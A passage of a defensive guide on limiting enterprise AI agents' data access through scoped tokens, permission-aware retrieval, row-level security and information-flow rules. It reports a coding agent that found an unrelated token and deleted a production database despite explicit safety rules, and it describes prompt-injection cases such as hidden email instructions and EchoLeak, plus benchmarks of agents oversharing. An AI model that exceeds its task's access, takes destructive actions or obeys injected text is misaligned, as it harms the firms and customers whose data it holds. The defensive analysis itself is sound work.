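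These are questions, so they give a company nothing to comply with. ExecutiveGov also reports that the paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to a model's context before it answers. A search assistant that only does this would therefore be outside the project. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments received and says that NIST will release material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

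The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the logging of events in AI systems, is further along. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft and says it contains requirements and an information model, for use with a risk management system. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives it a 2026 date and shows a European version at the final draft stage. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, an entry for an earlier draft, gives 14 June 2027 as the European publication date, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin.

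Following ISO/IEC 24970 is voluntary. Under the AI Act, a provider gains a legal presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Until ISO/IEC 24970 has that status, it can help a company design its log but provides no presumption of conformity.

### Vendors' claims of compliance

Some vendors already sell logging products as a way to comply with the AI Act. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* says that the company's product logs every inference step (each run of the model) and protects the log with hash chains and signatures. Each entry in a hash chain includes a digest of the previous entry, so later edits can be detected. This protection is useful, but Article 12 does not require it. The article does require logging of events relevant to the risks of a particular system, and a vendor cannot identify those events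 without knowing what the customer's agent does.

A record of every inference step may also fail to show whether the payment system did what the model proposed. A buyer should ask the vendor which legal provision the product addresses, which events it records and which parts of the duty the customer must still meet. The firm with the refund agent can ignore the claim about Article 12, though it may still want the hash chain.

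## Limiting which records an agent can reach

Even a complete log would not stop the refund agent from opening all 40,000 customer records. To prevent that, the firm has to decide which records each request justifies opening and enforce that decision outside the model. AI can still help people write and review the access policies, as *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out.

### The user, the agent and the task

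An agent's effective access should be the overlap of three sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Three limits determine which records an agent can reach: what the user who made the request may see, what the firm has approved the agent to see, and what the task needs. Suppose a support employee covers one region, where she may read 9,000 customer records and the fraud team's notes on those customers. The firm has approved the agent for customer records, orders and the refund policy, but not for fraud notes. When she asks about order 58213, the agent can't reach the other 31,000 customers' records because she may not see them, and it can't reach the fraud notes because the firm hasn't approved it to. Of what remains, the task needs only one customer record, one order and one policy document.

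If the firm ignored the user's permissions (U), an employee could use the agent to read records she cannot open herself. If it ignored the agent's own permissions (A), the agent would gain a director's access whenever a director used it. The task's limits (T) matter most when the customer's complaint contains an injected instruction, because without them the agent could follow that instruction and retrieve any of the 9,000 records.

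The firm can establish U and A from its staff directory and the agent's configuration, but T is harder to establish. Surapani and colleagues observe that software cannot check a tool call against a request such as "triage these tickets", because the request expresses a goal. They recommend turning the request into an explicit list of permitted operations, objects and recipients, with a time window and a limit on further delegation.

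*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent carries it out. The refund agent could confirm the damage from the order's complaint form, or it could read the customer's entire correspondence. The second plan may not work without every one of its permissions, even though the first plan discloses less. The review suggests that an agent should look for a plan within its existing permissions and ask for separate approval if it needs more.

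For a new agent, the work can go in this order:

1. List the agent's tasks. For each one, write down the records it needs, the changes it may make and the people it may send results to.
2. Register the agent under its own identity, with a named owner and a fixed list of tools and data sources. This sets A.
3. Identify the user at the start of each run and look up that person's current rights. This sets U.
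4. Work out T with ordinary code wherever possible. An order number already determines the customer, so the model has no need to choose one.
5. Issue a credential that covers only the overlap and expires when the task ends.
6. Enforce the same limit in the database or search index, in case a call bypasses the gateway.
7. Repeat the review whenever somebody adds or changes a tool. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar can gain email or payment powers without any change to its code.

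The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If the model declares what the task needs, an injected instruction can enlarge the declaration.

### Service accounts, user tokens and task tokens

The credential determines how much of this design the order database and payment system can enforce. The table compares three options for the refund.

| Credential | Records within reach | What the log can show | Main drawback |
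|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account with full rights | All 40,000 customers | The account's name | One fault exposes everything |
| The employee's delegated token | Her 9,000 customers, and often her other files | The employee, and the agent if the token names it | It reaches far beyond the task |
| Short-lived token for one task | One customer, one order, one policy | The employee, the agent and the task | The firm has to define the task and build a service to issue tokens |

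A shared account gives an agent the combined permissions of everyone who uses the account, when it should have only the permissions they have in common. *Agentic RAG architecture*, a page from the identity software vendor Okta, describes a workflow in which one agent plans and another makes changes. If both use the same account, the planner can also make changes. The account may also use a static key, which works for anyone who obtains it. A service account is still reasonable for a nightly job that no user starts, but each job should have its own account with only the rights it needs.

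A delegated token lets software act with some of a user's rights, usually through a standard called OAuth. This enforces U, and it may be enough for a search assistant that only reads documents the employee could open anyway. But permissions such as "email.send" do not specify the task, and Surapani and colleagues add that they remain in force after the task ends. Two extensions to OAuth help. One adds details of a particular transaction to the request for a token, and the other lets a service exchange the user's token for one meant for another system.

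A firm issues a task token just before the agent needs it. The agent must first prove what it is, which would normally require a credential, so the firm gives it a separate identity with no access to customer data. The token service then checks the user, the policy and the proposed call before granting access. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main gap is that companies have no widely adopted vocabulary for describing an approved task in terms that a database can enforce, so each firm has to write its own.

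*AgentCap* (2026) presents a working version for MCP tools. Its gateway accepts a call only with a signed permission tied to one agent and one session. The permission limits the action, resource, lifetime and budget. An agent can pass part of its permission to a sub-agent but never more than it holds. In its developers' tests on two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the system reduced successful attacks for every model tested and stopped all of them with GPT-5.4. However, it cannot prevent harm that a permission's terms allow, such as an unjustified refund on an order the agent is permitted to refund.

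### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. All the news reports draw on a public post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running the Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

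The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware reported that this also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Crane at first said that the newest usable backup was three months old, but later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

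The task concerned only the staging system, so the agent should not have had access to any credential that worked on production. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of what the token could do, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. A company can test what a token can do instead of relying on such warnings, since a token's rights may be much broader than the purpose it was created for.

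A well-designed task token alone would not have saved the database, because the agent used a different key it came across. PocketOS also needed to keep that key out of files the agent could read. Crane's project instructions included explicit safety rules, but the agent deleted the database anyway. It later wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but this does not prove why it acted.

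### Permission checks in document search

A token can limit the agent to a document store, but the search software still has to apply different access rights to different documents. Most such software divides documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can rank passages by their relevance to a question, but this ranking doesn't account for permissions.

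In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested retrieval with and without a permission check. They used 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants, which are groups that share a system but should not see one another's data. Of 300 queries seeking another tenant's documents, 98% to 100% returned at least one forbidden passage without the check, and none did with it. Of 90 prompt injections, 62% to 80% obtained forbidden text without the check, and none did with it. The check stopped the injections because it depended on the person's identity, not the wording of the prompt.

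The check has to run on a server that users cannot modify, since a compromised application could otherwise skip it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to reply, so the delay is a poor reason to leave it out.

Software can apply permissions before the search, by ranking only the documents the user may read, or afterwards, by ranking all documents and removing those the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, from the makers of a permission system, describes two ways to filter afterwards. The software can check each result separately, or fetch a list of everything the user may read and keep only the results on that list.

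Filtering results by permission after the search can leave the user with nothing. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the documents, the search returns the top 10, and permission is independent of relevance. Each result has a 95% chance of being forbidden, so an average of 0.5 results remain after filtering, and the chance that none remain is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

The usual remedy is to fetch more results than the agent needs. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) states when this fails. If the software fetches α times the number wanted, the final list is too short whenever more than 1 − 1/α of the fetched results are hidden. Fetching five times as many therefore works until more than 80% are hidden. For the employee who can read 5% of documents, the software would have to fetch 20 times as many, or 200 results, to get 10 readable ones on average, and about 45% of her searches would still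 return fewer than 10.

In a real company, a person's permission to read a document is rarely independent of its relevance to their question. A payroll officer who asks about salaries will probably find documents she can read, but if a warehouse worker asks the same question, all 200 results may be forbidden. An average across the whole company can therefore hide the searches that fail.

Arceo and Narsing found that filtering results by permission after the search misses more relevant passages as the index grows. They fetched five times as many results as they needed, filtered them, and measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the final five. That share was 100% with 100 passages in the index, 1% with 10,000, and 0.2% with 50,000. The filter still kept forbidden text out, but the results became less useful. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the permission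 filter during the search, which avoids the problem.

Checking permissions before retrieval need not make results worse. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this approach on stored memories and found no forbidden items in 200,000 contexts, while unrestricted retrieval put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. Checking first found as much permitted material as filtering after retrieval, but the test had only eight distracting items against a window of 20 results, so the later filter never ran short of permitted material.

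Filtering late also leaves less room for error, because the store has already returned the forbidden passage and only the filter keeps it from the model (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a study in which late filtering exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leakage from their version. The two studies probably counted different things, since a search can expose forbidden passages to the surrounding application even when a filter keeps them from the model.

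Agents that follow links from one record to another need another permission check at every link, because permission to read an order does not imply permission to read everything connected to it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that does this and notes that such controls often reduce speed or retrieval quality.

### Enforcing the rule inside the database

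With row-level security, an administrator attaches a rule to a database table, and the database applies it to every query. Queries should then return only the permitted rows, even if a developer forgets to add a filter or a model writes its own query. The agent must connect under an account that is subject to the rule, and the database must receive the identity of the user the agent is working for.

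Liu and colleagues report that handling search and permissions in a single database query cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The result comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which compared two versions of a search system holding 50,000 documents. One kept the embeddings and the permissions in separate tables and combined the results in application code. The other did everything in a single PostgreSQL query. The first version leaked when Budigi and Sirigiri simulated the kind of bugs that occur in application filters.

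The original paper is weaker evidence for row-level security than the survey suggests. Budigi and Sirigiri say that the database prevents leakage, but they do not show a rule attached to the table. The query they print selects the tenant with an ordinary condition, which a developer could leave out. The 0.2% leak rate came from simulated bugs, so it does not estimate how often real systems leak, and zero failures in 1,000 queries does not prove a rate of zero. The experiment does support putting the permission condition in the same query as the search. For tenant searches, this also reduced the typical response time from 1.77 to 0.46 milliseconds.

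Row-level security can leak hidden data through query timing. PostgreSQL sometimes evaluates part of a query on all rows before it removes the hidden ones, so a query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, used this delay to reconstruct whole records. An attacker can ask whether any salary lies within a range, time the reply, halve the range and repeat. The attack needs many flexible queries, which an agent could supply if it is allowed to write its own database queries. A tool that accepts only an order number gives an attacker much less control over the query.

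The table compares these methods, along with the option of giving each group a separate index.

| Method | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Keeps forbidden text in the store and returns a full list | The permission labels in the index may be out of date |
| Filter after the search | Can check current permissions in the source system | Results may be few or missing, and one failed check exposes text |
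| Separate index for each group | Prevents any search from crossing the boundary | Documents shared between groups need several copies |
| Row-level security | Does not depend on each developer remembering a filter | Wrong labels or the wrong user identity defeat it, and timing can reveal hidden rows |

For most document stores, it makes sense to filter before the search and check the few results again afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both steps in its main example, along with a separate index for the most restricted documents. Row-level security is a better fit for customer and order tables.

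### When several people take part

So far U has covered one person, but an agent often works for one person and writes to another. *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant searches with Alice's permissions. Bob hid instructions in his email that lead the assistant to retrieve confidential documents and encode their contents in an innocent-looking reply. Alice reads the draft, notices nothing wrong and sends it.

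Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose letting an assistant use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to read it. U becomes the overlap of all participants' rights. In the example, Bob can no longer use his instructions to obtain anything he could not already read. If someone joins a group conversation later, the software must also recheck what is already in the context, because earlier searches did not account for the new person's rights.

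The rule is strict, and its drawback is clearest when one participant is outside the company. A customer may read her own order but not the firm's internal refund policy, so the agent could not use the policy while writing to her. The firm could split the work into two runs. The first would consult the policy and choose a decision from a fixed list, such as "refund approved", and the second would write the email from that decision and the order. This keeps the policy's text out of the second run, though the decision still reveals a little about the policy.

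Some firms would find this rule too restrictive for everyday messages between colleagues. But Alice's review did not protect her, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters on the model's input or output cannot guarantee protection either. The rule is easiest to justify when a message comes from outside the company or when the searchable documents include highly confidential ones.

The consequences are greater for fine-tuning, in which a company continues a model's training on its own documents. Retrieval can apply different permissions to each request, but with a fine-tuned model the same learned information is available in every conversation. The model may repeat or paraphrase a confidential document, and a filter cannot identify which training document an answer came from. Bhatt and colleagues therefore conclude that a company may give the model only to people authorised to read every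 document used in the fine-tuning.

Suppose 100 support employees may read 5,000 resolved tickets, and 10 of them may also read 800 fraud files. A model trained on the tickets can serve all 100 people. If the firm adds a single fraud file to the training data, the other 90 lose access to the model. The firm has to choose between training on more documents and serving more people.

Finding the best combination of people and documents across a large company is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that starts from the access control lists already attached to documents. For each distinct list, the software collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read the whole collection. It then picks the combination with the most permitted person-document pairs. Microsoft offers a version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product.

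By the same rule, an employee who loses access to one training document should lose access to the model trained on it. A firm whose permissions change often may do better to keep confidential material in a searchable store than to train a model on it.

### Wrong labels and learned filters

Permission checks are only as reliable as the labels they use. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee of no leakage assumes that every document has the correct owner and that the sign-in system assigns every user to the correct tenant. If someone labels a confidential contract "all staff", a working check will still release it.

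Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels from a collection of 192 documents and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open, a policy known as failing open. The models then copied protected text word for word at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. A system that fails closed would hide unlabelled documents. Some employees would not find files they need, but they would complain and somebody would add the labels, whereas an error that releases a document may go unnoticed. The survey also cites work on searches that follow links between records, where defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels.

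Some products try to avoid labelling by having a model infer who should see a document. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, such a filter had an F1 score of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 combines wrongful blocks and wrongful releases into one measure, on which 1 is perfect. In another study they cite, a confidentiality filter caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have caught when users did not name the project they were asking about. A learned filter could still help staff find documents with suspicious labels, but it should not decide access.

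Nearly all of this research comes from people testing their own systems, and 25 of the 26 papers in the survey that measure access control report an improvement. The failures are more informative than the successes because the researchers had little reason to look for them.

### Stale permissions, copies and files shared too widely

A correct label can become wrong later. A search index usually contains copies of documents with the permissions they had when the index last copied them. If a manager revokes an employee's access to a folder at 9 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, the agent can still retrieve the folder's documents for that employee for another 15 hours.

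Budigi and Sirigiri removed this delay by storing documents, embeddings and permissions in one database and updating them together. Where that isn't practical, the software can filter the index first, so that the search returns enough results, and then check the source system's current permissions for the few documents it is about to pass to the model. This second check removes any documents that have become forbidden since the index was last updated.

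The agent may also keep copies of records in its own memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested mem0, a program that stores information for agents to reuse. Mem0 returned a revoked record in none of 81 cases with its standard filter on, but in all 81 with the filter off. With the filter off, the agents chose an unsafe action in 42.1% of 810 trials, and a defence placed in the prompt reduced this only to 36.0%. Any system that stores information for an agent therefore needs to remove revoked records before the model receives them.

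Deleting a record may not fully remove it. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which embeddings marked as deleted stayed in the index, and an attacker with access to it could reconstruct text from them until the index was rebuilt. A firm should therefore list every index, cache and memory that receives a document, and decide how quickly a deletion or permission change must reach each one.

None of these checks protects a file that its owner shared too widely. Suppose a manager once gave the whole company access to a salary spreadsheet. Few employees would have found it, because they would have needed to know its name or location. An agent that searches by meaning can find it when somebody asks what a colleague earns, and the permission check will allow this because everyone has access.

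Before connecting an agent, the firm should list the files that large groups can open and review those most likely to contain personal or confidential data. This may take months in a large company. In the meantime, the firm can restrict the agent to folders already reviewed, even if the user has access to others. The agent can still leak anything it can read in those folders, so the firm also needs to limit how much of that material enters the agent's context for each task.

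## Limiting how much data enters the agent's context for one task

A payroll manager is allowed to open her company's salary file, so an agent working for her can open it too. If she asks the agent to email a catering supplier about next year's contract, it might search for catering costs, find the salary file because it lists the canteen staff, and include their salaries in the email. If the company checks only the manager's own permissions, it won't block this, because she is allowed to read the file and email the supplier.

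An access control list specifies who may open a file, but not whether its contents belong in a particular email, which depends on the task and the recipient. The firm therefore also has to limit what the agent fetches for each task and what it can do with that data.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity describes what went wrong. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information does not in itself violate privacy. The violation comes from sharing it in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, list five features of a flow of information:

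- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about (the canteen staff)
- the sender (the payroll manager, through her agent)
- the recipient (the supplier)
- the type of data (salaries)
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes (to agree a catering contract)

A change in one feature can make the flow acceptable. The manager may send the same salaries to the firm's payroll bureau so that it can pay the staff, but not so that it can sell them loans.

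These norms are harder to enforce than permissions because most are unwritten and people disagree about them. Fu and colleagues asked three office workers to judge whether items were appropriate to share. Each pair agreed on 81% to 88.5% of the items, so even a perfect filter would sometimes contradict a sensible employee.

### How often agents overshare in CI-Work

CI-Work is a set of 125 simulated workplace tasks. In each one, an agent searches sources such as email, chat and calendars, then sends some of what it found to a colleague or an outsider. A task usually contains four essential entries, which the message needs, and four sensitive ones, which are related to the subject but should not reach the recipient. A language model simulates the tools, and GPT-5.2 judges which entries the agent disclosed.

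The table shows results for nine models and for GPT-5 under two defensive prompts. A violation is a task in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive entry.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Sensitive entries leaked | Essential entries conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
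| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to reason about sender, recipient and each entry | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best privacy score but left out almost half of what its messages needed to contain. Across models and types of recipient, agents that conveyed more essential entries also tended to leak more (a moderate correlation of about 0.4). Some agents did well on both, so protecting privacy doesn't always mean leaving out essential entries.

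The defensive prompts had a similar drawback. With the simpler one, GPT-5's violations fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the essential content it conveyed fell by 12. In a task with four essential entries, that is a drop from about 3.7 entries to 3.2, or roughly one more needed fact missing from every second message. The second prompt reduced violations almost as much and lost less content. The privacy gain is uncertain, because 6.5 points is only about eight of 125 tasks.

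Messages to people outside the company generally leaked less than internal ones, and messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. GPT-5 broke a norm in 36% of messages to superiors and 16.7% of external messages. Even the external rate is far too high for the salaries a payroll manager handles.

Fu and colleagues also found that GPT-5 committed more violations when users asked it to be thorough, and nearly twice as many when the request listed particular sources. The second result partly measures whether the agent follows instructions. In the printed example, a manager tells the agent to mention to an employee that his promotion may be delayed, and following that instruction could itself be a leak. The larger versions of GPT-4.1 also leaked more than the smaller ones, and extra reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly.

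The true rates are probably a little higher than these. The automatic judge agreed with the majority of the three office workers 88% of the time, and in 38 of the 43 disagreements it missed a disclosure that the majority had noticed.

In one experiment, as the number of entries of each kind rose from 1 to 12, GPT-5 violated norms in more tasks but leaked a smaller share of the sensitive entries. Both can happen because more sensitive entries give the agent more chances to leak one. Suppose an agent leaks 20% of sensitive entries when each task has one, and 5% when each has 12. If the leaks are independent, the share of tasks with a violation rises from 20% to 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

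The agent also conveyed a much smaller share of the essential entries as the number of entries grew. Essential and sensitive entries increased together in this test, so it cannot separate the effect of extra sensitive data from the effect of a longer, harder task. The test therefore does not establish that retrieving less would improve both privacy and usefulness.

### Newer models, and tests that vary retrieval alone

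The models in CI-Work date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still overshare. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, built from eight models, on 936 tasks across 11 applications. When each task was run once, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 agents completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean few leaks.

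These figures do not show how often such agents leak in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that invite oversharing, such as requests for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents are more useful. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code, so a firm should test the whole agent it plans to use and not rely on results for the model. A single run without a leak is also weak evidence that an agent won't leak, since repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

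The agents protected obvious secrets better than ordinary details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter that searches only for card and identity numbers would cover the data that agents already handle best. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate applications on a computer, also found that some of the agents best at completing tasks were among the leakiest. Twelve of the 15 agents it tested failed more than half the scenarios.

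Few experiments vary only the amount of retrieved text. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) did this for medical questions with a small model, GPT-5-nano. Retrieving three passages instead of one raised the usefulness score from 4.30 to 4.88 and increased leakage only moderately. Limiting answers to 100 words affected leakage much more, reducing it from 54.6% to 14.8% even though the model still had the full context. Usefulness was still 4.53.

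*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) varied the size of the private source behind an agent. A larger source exposed more content, but leakage did not rise steadily with size. In the tests on agents' stored memories, leakage was at its maximum for all five providers at every size tested.

An agent cannot repeat a record it never received, which is a better argument for retrieving less than these results are. This holds for any model and any prompt, but only if the limit keeps the sensitive record out. The results cover only one to three passages, which is too narrow a range to show that halving the context halves the leaks, and a short answer can still contain a salary.

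### Returning less to the agent

The simplest method is to return named fields instead of whole records. To refund a kettle, the agent needs the order's status, the amount paid, the payment reference and a way to reach the customer, but not her date of birth or her other orders. Developers should hard-code this list in the tool, because agents that can choose the fields often ask for more than they need.

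*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on older models with 1,182 invented cases. None involved an attacker, and every task could be completed without touching unneeded personal data. In cases about which fields to request, the same tool accepted either a short list or a request for everything. Across all types of case, the agents took in personal data outside the task's scope in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-5.1 and 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents that completed more tasks generally took in more unneeded data, and defensive prompts reduced the problem only slightly.

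*GapLeak* (2026) explains why telling an agent to use less data has little effect. The instruction narrows what the agent is authorised to use, but the agent can still access the more sensitive sources. The tool or the gateway therefore has to enforce the limit.

Fetching data on demand also reduces what enters the context. Some applications load a customer's entire file at the start in case the agent needs it. The refund agent can instead fetch the order first, then the policy, and the customer's correspondence only if the complaint form is unclear. This takes more calls and slows the reply, and the amount of data fetched still needs a cap because the model decides what to fetch. Some values never need to reach the model. If the email tool accepts "the customer on order 58213" as a recipient, ordinary software can fill in the address.

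The firm can also hide tools the task does not need. A refund agent that cannot see the tool for exporting customer lists is unlikely to call it, though the gateway should refuse the call anyway. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, tested this kind of filter with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks with prompt injections. Before each task, the model chose the smallest set of tools it expected to need. The average attack success rate fell from 44.4% to 8.9%, but success on normal tasks also fell, from 83.8% to 71.2%. The model has to predict which tools it will need before it has seen any data. For a routine job such as refunds, developers can work out the list from past cases, which would probably cause a smaller drop in success on normal tasks.

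The same paper proposes AgentSandbox, which limits the data passed to each subtask. It works in five steps:

1. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile and receives the request.
2. A data minimiser selects the part of the profile that the task needs.
3. A temporary agent receives only that part and deals with outside services.
4. A firewall checks every message between the temporary agent and those services.
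5. A response filter checks the result before it returns to the persistent agent, and the temporary agent is deleted.

When the minimiser cannot determine whether the task justifies a disclosure, the system can ask the user instead of refusing. For the refund, the subtask that writes the apology might receive only the customer's first name, the product and the outcome.

AgentSandbox cut successful attacks to 4.3% and still completed 82.0% of normal tasks. These figures are for all five parts together, so they don't show how much the minimiser contributed, and they cover only one style of attack. The minimiser follows a policy written as a prompt, so it can misjudge what a task needs. A fixed list of fields is safer when the task is predictable.

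### Limits on rows, calls and sessions

Even a tool that returns only a few fields can expose a whole database if the agent calls it often enough. Suppose the firm allows 20 rows a call and 15 calls a session, with a session lasting for one support conversation. The most that one session can expose is:

20 × 15 = 300 records

A limit of 300 records per session is 0.75% of the 40,000 customers, but 134 sessions could cover everyone if no record came up twice. The support employee who may read 9,000 records could collect them all in 30 sessions. If 40 employees each run ten sessions a day, the team reaches 134 sessions about a third of the way through the day.

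The limits must therefore also apply across sessions. With a daily limit of 60 different customers per employee, the employee with access to 9,000 records would need 150 days to read them all. The whole team could still read 2,400 records a day and cover the full database in 17 days, so the firm also needs a limit on the agent's total. The gateway should tie these counts to the employee's and the agent's identities, because a session's count returns to zero when somebody opens a new one.

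Tightening the limit on records per call often achieves more than adding other limits. A refund starts from an order number, so the lookup can be restricted to one customer's record. A session of 15 calls then exposes at most 15 records, and retrieving the whole database would take at least 2,667 sessions. The firm should also limit how much text each call returns, since a single record may contain ten years of correspondence.

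A session should end when its task is finished. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the context between tasks is secure but discards information the agent might reuse. For customer records, this loss is usually small. If the employee's next question is about another customer, an agent that keeps the old context could put the first customer's details in an email to the second.

The number of records an agent retrieves does not measure what someone can work out from them. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where a person could combine harmless queries to learn a protected fact. For example, an agent might provide a department's total salary before and after one person joins. The difference reveals that person's pay, though neither total does. An agent that combines calendars, messages and customer records can draw similar conclusions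 from sources that are each harmless. None of the mechanisms in their review limits the total information an agent gathers based on its task. A limit on the number of records is a rough substitute, but it does slow bulk collection.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already read

As with the misdirected refund email, reading a salary file and emailing a supplier may each be legitimate. A gateway can stop the combination only if it remembers the first step when it judges the second. In its simplest form, such a rule works like this:

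1. The firm gives each data source a label, such as "public", "customer" or "confidential".
2. When the agent reads from a source, the gateway adds that label to the session.
3. Each tool that sends data out has a list of the labels it accepts for each type of recipient.
4. The gateway refuses any message that breaks the list, whatever the message contains.

Under this rule, the payroll manager's agent could read the salary file but could no longer email the supplier in the same session. The gateway does not have to find salaries in the text, so the rule still works if the agent paraphrases them.

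The rule stops a session that has touched one confidential file from sending even a harmless message outside the company. It would make the refund agent useless, because reading customer data would stop it from writing to customers. For that agent, the firm could allow a customer's data to go only to the address on that customer's record. For more varied work, the software can label each piece of data separately. It can also check only the final message, as *GapLeak* did for agents that browse the web. That check removed most unauthorised disclosures without further reducing task success, but it missed some, so it is less reliable than a gateway's refusal.

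Labels can cover trust as well as secrecy, so the gateway can mark a customer's complaint as untrusted. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it writes to any system, even if the tool is on its approved list. For the refund, this means checking the payment against live data after the agent has read the complaint. If the firm asks a person to approve the payment, the request should show the amount, the recipient and the sources that influenced the proposal.

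EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows why both kinds of label matter. An email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data the recipient could access, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Copilot's search respected the user's permissions, but untrusted text and private data ended up in the same context, and Copilot could send data outside the company. A firm can prevent this combination by keeping outsiders' emails out of runs that handle private files, or by blocking those runs from sending messages outside the company.

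Two research designs, FIDES and CaMeL, apply such rules to individual values. Both have the agent write its plan as code, which other software can analyse before and during execution. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces its policy with fixed rules. CaMeL takes the plan only from the user's request and runs it in its own interpreter, so text the agent reads later cannot add a step.

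For the refund, the plan might be to look up order 58213, read the complaint, check the policy, pay the original card and email the customer. If the complaint contains a request for a copy of the customer list, the model may treat it as legitimate, but the plan has no step that fetches the list. The complaint can still distort the agent's account of the damage, so the payment needs its own check.

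Surapani and colleagues classify information-flow controls of this kind as evaluated prototypes, with evidence from single agents or single organisations. They credit the controls with substantial coverage of enforcement at the moment of the call. But the controls only partly limit what an agent can gather over many calls, and tracking a label through a summary or an agent's memory is still unsolved. Christodorescu and colleagues add that writing the plan as code requires tools with clear meanings, such as "refund order", which an agent that works by clicking on a screen does not have. The designs are also a poor fit for open-ended investigations, in which each document determines where to look next. A firm can apply the simpler session rule at its gateway now, though some staff will have to start a second session to send an email.

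### When the agent has too little to work with

A limit can itself cause a wrong action. If the surname search that returned 212 customers is capped at 20 rows, the customer with the broken kettle may not be among them. If the output doesn't show that another 192 customers matched, the agent may choose the closest match and refund the wrong person. A better tool returns no customer records, only the number of matches and a request for an order number. This exposes less data than the cap and prevents the mistake.

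Missing documents cause similar errors. If the refund policy promises a full refund on page 1 and excludes clearance items on page 3, a search that returns one passage may give the agent the promise without the exclusion. The policy contains no personal data, so the firm gains little by limiting how much of it the agent retrieves. Limits should be tight for customer records and generous for rules and instructions.

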